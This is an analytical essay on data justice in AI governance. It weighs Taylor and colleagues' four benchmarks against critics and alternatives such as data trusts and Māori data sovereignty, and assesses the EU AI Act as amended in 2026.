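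The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled to first meet in July 2026, is open to a much wider range of states. TEDIC and its allies sent recommendations to the consultation beforehand, asking for regional meetings with real power over the agenda, testimony from communities in local languages, and confidential channels for organisations in repressive countries. A consultation lets such groups give their views, but the organisers can ignore them.

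Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, identify a recent turn in privacy and AI law towards participation by affected groups. The fourth premise now needs a qualification, because a few large Southern states do have seats in the negotiations, though with limited influence. Most of their citizens have about as little part in the negotiations as before.

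### Southern governments and their citizens

Including India's government in decisions about AI still leaves out some people in India. Aapti's *Collecting Data Constructing the Criminal* (2025) describes a national network of police records that state police forces have used to try out predictive policing. A planned successor would link these records to prison and other databases. Lopez Solano and colleagues cite findings of caste bias in Indian police registers of repeat offenders, and warn that a central database would entrench the use of these registers. The Indian state can do all this without help from American technology companies or the European Union.

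Taylor and her co-authors have a reasonable answer, because their test of inclusiveness applies to every government, including their own. Dutch authorities flagged families for possible benefit fraud on grounds such as dual nationality. They also ran SyRI, a system that pooled public records to score people's risk of welfare fraud, until a court stopped it in 2020. Poverty, foreign nationality and police suspicion can keep people out of decisions in rich and poor countries alike. The outcomes of complaints may differ more, since the Dutch court could end SyRI, whereas South Africa's judges had to let CPS continue under a contract they had ruled invalid.

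Data justice research has itself left people out. Leslie and colleagues note that the early work came mostly from Anglo-European universities. That has begun to change. Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* presents eighteen 2026 conference papers by researchers across Africa, several of whom also treat AI governance as a question of power and democratic accountability.

### Payal Arora's objection

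Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks critics of technology overlook what people in the South want from it. In D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, Arora calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair". Afghan women whom the Taliban have barred from education use chatbots for learning and conversation. Gay people in countries that criminalise homosexuality ask AI tools whether their feelings are normal. Children whose parents cannot help with homework or pay a tutor use AI instead. Arora accepts that the tools make mistakes, but argues they are better than no support.

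Taylor's cases are mostly about harm, and they explain how data systems fail poor people much better than why so many poor people choose to use them. Arora's examples of benefits come from an interview and don't establish how common those benefits are, but they are hard to dismiss.

The two agree more about power. Arora blames the concentration of power in very few hands and says that no meaningful mechanism holds the companies accountable. Lopez Solano and colleagues cite Arora's earlier work on the colonial roots of information systems. Taylor's 2017 framework also asked for wider access to technology and a share in its benefits, so she does not need to defend pessimism.

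They would probably disagree about what heavy use proves. Lopez Solano and colleagues, drawing on Taylor's 2021 article, distinguish consent people give willingly, because they agree that something is in the public interest, from consent they give out of necessity. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because she cannot safely talk to her family is consenting out of necessity. She may still be much better off using it, and a regulator who removed the chatbot to protect her would be deciding without her. Taylor can argue that she deserves better terms, such as a guarantee that her government will never see the conversation. But if affected people should define their own interests, somebody has to ask her whether she would accept the risk, and a government that criminalises her is unlikely to do so.

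## What Taylor proposes instead

Taylor and her co-authors propose four benchmarks rather than a model law. A legislator or campaigner can apply them to a bill, an existing law or an institution that manages data. Lopez Solano and colleagues developed the benchmarks from Taylor's three pillars in their study for the European Parliament, so most of the examples concern the EU. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* presents the benchmarks as a general test of whether a way of governing AI will redistribute power.

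### The four benchmarks

On public infrastructure and public goods, Lopez Solano and colleagues ask whether a model directs benefits mainly to the public and protects the public systems that provide them. These systems include welfare, education, courts and elections, along with servers and software. A government that hands one of them to a company may lose the means to hold anyone accountable for it, as South Africa did with CPS. Lopez Solano and colleagues want governments to pay for public computing, so that schools, hospitals and community groups have an alternative to the largest commercial providers.

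Under Taylor's proposal, a model's inclusiveness depends first on whether it treats rights as belonging to everyone it affects, or gives priority to citizens and people close to the institutions in charge. It also depends on whether the model allows for differences in people's ability to claim their rights. A law that gave everyone ten days to appeal online would do badly on the second criterion, because it would treat a lawyer and a newly arrived refugee identically.

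Contestability and accountability depend on whether a model takes into account that people will disagree, refuse and bring claims, and offers redress that fits with democratic institutions. Hintz (2025), in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, quotes the 2025 article's remark that contestability "is a question of power, not design". A well-designed complaint form is little use to someone who loses her benefits while waiting for an answer. Lopez Solano and colleagues would share oversight with trade unions, municipalities and other local bodies, because harms from AI often become visible only after many small complaints build up.

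Global responsibility requires lawmakers to consider what their rules will do abroad as well as at home.

The benchmarks have no scores or thresholds, and they can conflict. For example, a health ministry might want everyone's records for an excellent public purpose, while some patients want to refuse. Lopez Solano and colleagues partly address this when they write that a system with no room for contestation needs more work "however pressing the public needs it addresses". This comes close to making contestability a requirement that overrides the other benchmarks, but they don't say how many refusals the ministry should accept before the records become useless.

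### Global responsibility and the rule of law

Lopez Solano and colleagues argue that the EU's global responsibility is to avoid setting harmful norms and to support local institutions rather than replace them. They reject the idea that the EU should help other countries adopt good laws, writing that this is "not a responsibility to offer templates and transplants". The EU has this duty because its rules become norms elsewhere whether or not anyone in Brussels intends it. For example, if the EU treats a dubious technology as acceptable once a company has assessed its risks, another government can cite that as a reason to buy it.

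Lopez Solano and colleagues use the rule of law to explain how countries can share a value without following the same template. In a narrow sense, the rule of law means order. More broadly, it can include human rights, democratic institutions and the gradual achievement of social and economic rights. They also contrast a "thin" description of whether institutions provide fairness, due process and accountability with a "thick" description of how people use and govern data in a particular place. One country could satisfy the principle by hearing disputes about farm data in a specialist tribunal, and another by hearing them through a farmers' association with a right of appeal to the courts.

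Local interpretation of the rule of law has to have limits, since almost any government will say that it respects the rule of law in its own way. The study sets a minimum: constraints on arbitrary power, protection of liberty, protection against discrimination, and rules that are general and reasonably stable. An unaccountable security agency would not meet that minimum under any local interpretation.

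The authors' policy advice is less consistent. They urge the EU to lead in defining emotion recognition as pseudoscience, and say it is well placed to establish internationally agreed procedures for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights. Agreeing on a procedure is different from copying a statute, but the EU's influence over the agreement would come from the same large market that leads other countries to copy its statutes.

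### Trusts, cooperatives and Māori data

The 2025 article also examines alternatives to the current data market, including public data trusts, data cooperatives and Indigenous data sovereignty. These three differ most clearly in who makes the decisions.

In a public data trust, a public institution gathers data from various sources and decides who may use it, with public consultation and strong accountability. It may also require companies to contribute data they collected privately. Barcelona popularised the idea with its 2018 digital plan, which treated data as city infrastructure. The city also put "data sovereignty" clauses into public service contracts to secure access to data, and worked with Amsterdam on DECODE, an initiative that ran three pilots.

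A trust has an obvious advantage on the public goods benchmark, but public control does not guarantee that it will meet the others. For example, the Dutch authorities ran SyRI themselves, yet the people it scored had little chance to contest the result.

Lopez Solano and colleagues say that large technology firms have used trusts and stewardship arrangements outside Europe to gain control over data's public value, but they don't describe a particular trust where this happened. Their best evidence comes from Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, who studied India's proposal to treat non-personal data as a community resource. Gurumurthy and Chami argue that the stewardship models promoted by the private sector tend to legitimise companies' claims to own data with public value, and to make the most powerful parties its guardians. In "data collaboratives", companies and public bodies pool data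 under an independent third party, but the companies can likewise dominate that party's decisions and gain access to public records. Trusts are also expensive to maintain, which gives a city short of money a reason to involve a company.

Members of a data cooperative pool their data voluntarily and make the rules together. Many cooperatives are alternatives to commercial platforms. For example, migrants in Ecuador created the delivery app TURPI, and photographers sell their work through Stocksy. A cooperative does well on contestability because its members can vote or leave. It does less well on inclusiveness, because people who never joined have no vote, even though a model trained on members' data can be used to sort them too.

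The study gives no example of a firm capturing a cooperative, and dependence seems the more likely danger. A drivers' cooperative that rents computing from a large cloud provider and reaches customers through a commercial app store might govern its own data well and still have little control over its business.

Indigenous data sovereignty starts from a people's political claim to govern itself. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises Indigenous peoples' right to take part in decisions through their own procedures, and the data sovereignty movement applies this right to data about Indigenous people, lands and resources. In 2018 the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga published principles for data in New Zealand, which include Māori authority over the data, a continuing connection to its Indigenous context, a balance between individual rights and collective interests,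 collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship.

Māori advocates and New Zealand's statistics office agreed on a joint work programme that aims to bring a Māori worldview into decisions about public data through co-design. In 2022, Lopez Solano and colleagues thought the work on administrative data was promising but described extending it to other areas as "complicated".

This arrangement is probably the most inclusive of the three, because Māori take part as a people with their own laws and values. It depends on a recognised community with representatives who can negotiate. Lopez Solano and colleagues acknowledge that power is unequal within communities, and an agreement with leaders may not help a member who disagrees with them.

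The study also does not describe a firm capturing Māori data governance, though a company can bypass it. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on web audio that included the Māori language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that had declined to sell its own recordings to a technology company, objected. An agreement with the national statistics office could not have prevented OpenAI from using the audio.

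Lopez Solano and colleagues conclude that none of these models is useful on its own. They recommend starting with a particular public good, such as fair access to housing, and then choosing a tool that suits it. This is sensible and makes capture easier to notice, since a trust set up to improve housing can be judged by whether people are better housed.

### Testing the EU AI Act

Lopez Solano and colleagues applied their benchmarks to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which has since changed a great deal. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment withdrew nothing already in force and added two bans, effective from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

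The amendment also postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The EU's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. A late voluntary standard can therefore postpone a binding law, which gives some support to the authors' worry about standards bodies.

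Several of the 2022 criticisms no longer hold, or hold only in part.

| Criticism of the 2021 draft | The Act in December 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can complain about an AI system | Any person or organisation can complain to a national authority | No |
| Interest groups have no role | They can complain, and EU rules on representative actions now cover the Act | No |
| No assessment of effects on fundamental rights before use | Public bodies and some private deployers must assess many high-risk systems, from December 2027 | In part |
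| Emotion recognition depends mainly on transparency and consent | A ban covers workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions | In part |
| People cannot challenge a regulator's decision | The Act creates no such right, though national law may | Largely |
| Groups that an algorithm creates have no claim | The Act creates no claim for them | Yes |

The right to complain is broad but weak. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the amended text, under which anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* adds that a complainant needs no specific interest, so a migrants' organisation could complain when the people affected are afraid to. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant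 to a decision or to compensation. The complainant must also allege an infringement, which will be difficult for most stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 because the main duties do not apply before then.

The law on emotion recognition is now much closer to what Lopez Solano and colleagues wanted. Two of their examples were job applicants and students in monitored exams, who cannot refuse without losing an opportunity. The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education covers both, since the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Act's original bans have applied since February 2025 and that authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

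Their third example was a migrant at a border, where the Act still treats such tools as high-risk if other law permits them. This is hard to defend. If a system cannot reliably infer fear or deceit from a student's face, it will not do better with an exhausted asylum seeker, who has far more to lose. Authorities also register high-risk systems for migration and border control in a non-public part of the EU database, which makes these systems harder to contest.

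People outside the EU get some protection, but it depends on where a system is sold or used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers deployers located in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU. A Kenyan applying for a European visa could therefore benefit from the duties of the authority that assesses her application, and the wording of the complaint right does not exclude her. If a Kenyan employer screens her with a system that a European company sells only in Kenya, the Act probably does not protect her.

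The same gap appears to allow exports of banned systems. The Act prohibits companies from placing these systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. But the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) shows that "placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and "putting into service" means supplying it for use in the EU. A European company could apparently build an emotion recognition system for schools and sell it only abroad. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed covering EU companies that supply prohibited systems outside the EU, but the final law omitted this. Separate export controls require licences for some surveillance technology, but they do not follow the Act's list of bans.

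This is the Act's clearest failure under the four benchmarks. The EU has judged certain systems too harmful for people in Europe, and it is hard to see why its companies should be free to sell them elsewhere. Foreign governments can ban these systems too, but Lopez Solano and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that EU technologies were being sold abroad without guidance on possible rights violations.

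The Act also does little for public infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists the functioning of the internal market first among its purposes, and it still mostly regulates AI as a product. It may be unfair to expect a product law to build public data centres. The benchmark is more useful for judging the EU's programme as a whole, including its spending.

### Civil society as a maker of norms

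The work on the AI Act assumes that a government or parliament will apply the benchmarks. But in *Rebooting the global consensus* (2025), de Souza and Taylor argue that civil society groups are already making international norms for data and AI, and that governments should take this work as seriously as norm-making by states.

The norm De Souza and Taylor identify is "nothing about us without us", a slogan best known from the disability rights movement. Applied to data, it means that people represented in datasets should be able to give or refuse permission through democratic representation. They contrast this with an international consensus that data is a commodity. The groups they study object that data remains connected to people's bodies, land, communities and labour after it is collected, so a company cannot treat it as detached from them.

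International relations scholars call people who promote a new standard of behaviour "norm entrepreneurs". The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how such norms spread. Campaigners persuade some governments, and once enough have accepted a norm, others follow to appear legitimate. Eventually people take the norm for granted. Disability campaigners achieved much of this with the 2006 UN convention, which requires governments to consult disabled people closely on decisions that concern them.

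De Souza and Taylor's proposal has an advantage over individual consent, because a community can refuse a use of data that no single member could stop. The Māori agreement shows roughly what this might involve. But states were willing to negotiate a treaty with disabled people's organisations, whereas the civil society coalition at New Delhi had no place in the negotiations. A norm can also have wide support long before anyone follows it, and companies have many ways to consult people without letting them refuse.

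Another problem is who speaks for "us". Trade unions and Indigenous nations have procedures for choosing representatives, though members may dispute them. The people Cambridge Analytica grouped as lookalikes had no such procedures.

### Criticisms and replies

Hintz is broadly sympathetic to the benchmarks but thinks they need to explain more fully how affected people would take part in decisions. A seat in a data cooperative gives someone influence over that cooperative, but not over whether the police adopt facial recognition. Hintz therefore wants to democratise governance itself, through citizen juries and assemblies as well as older methods such as campaigning and community activism.

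The evidence for citizen juries is mixed. Research by Hintz and colleagues in the UK found that people without expertise could discuss data and AI in depth and make recommendations, some of which directly affected policy. Many participants also found the experience empowering. But the juries usually gave them no decision-making power, and the organisers had considerable freedom to frame the questions and steer participants towards accepting data uses. For example, a jury might have to choose between two versions of a fraud detection system when its members would prefer neither, which does little to make governance more democratic.

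Some of Taylor's other work helps answer Hintz. Lopez Solano and colleagues had already proposed giving local organisations a share of oversight, and cited India's Janta Parliament, where a coalition of civil society groups deliberated on digital rights. De Souza and Taylor's norm would go further than most citizen juries because it includes a right to refuse. These proposals don't settle who would have the final say if a local body rejected a system that an elected government wanted.

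Lina Dencik, Taylor's co-author on company ethics, raises a more political objection. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but argues that powerful interests pursuing unfettered AI development have pushed governance agendas aside. The benchmarks will have real meaning only if they account for this and connect to political mobilisation. Two months earlier, Dencik had made collective responses to data systems the subject of *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*

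I'd expect this objection to worry Taylor more than Hintz's, because it concerns whether anyone will adopt the benchmarks at all.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act partly supports it. The EU kept its bans and added two more, but it delayed the duties that would affect far more companies, citing a heavier compliance burden than expected. A legislature can postpone rules even if they would pass a good test of governance.

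Taylor, de Souza, Martin and López-Solano answered the commentaries in September 2025. In *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*, they consider whether the "AI wars", the competition over AI, make data governance obsolete, and discuss the arguments for contesting its capture and present limits. The "also" in their title implies that data governance still matters. This is reasonable, since competition over AI makes data more valuable to companies and governments, and gives the people the data describes more reason to want control over it. The abstract does not respond separately to Hintz on citizen participation or to Dencik on mobilisation.

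Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Jan Thomas Mollema take the opposite approach. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* (2024), they argue that states should agree on common rules for shared problems, with proper standardisation and coordination. They warn that if the major powers keep their separate systems of regulation, stronger powers will dominate weaker ones by imposing their cultural assumptions through AI and the laws that govern it. Other people may then suffer hermeneutical injustice, meaning they lack shared concepts for describing what has happened to them and so cannot make others understand it.

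Companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who favours plural rules. Lopez Solano and colleagues themselves predict that if the EU limited the energy use of large computing systems, the biggest platforms would probably look for "more compliant authorities in lower-income countries". Europe's computing would then be cleaner because the data centres had moved to a poorer country.

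Taylor and her co-authors do not appear to have replied to Gwagwa and Mollema, whose essay is about the UN compact, not the benchmarks. They could reply that plural institutions can still have a common minimum, such as an agreed procedure for assessing effects on rights or a ban on exporting prohibited systems. States would still have to negotiate that minimum, and the poorest would have the least power to insist on it.
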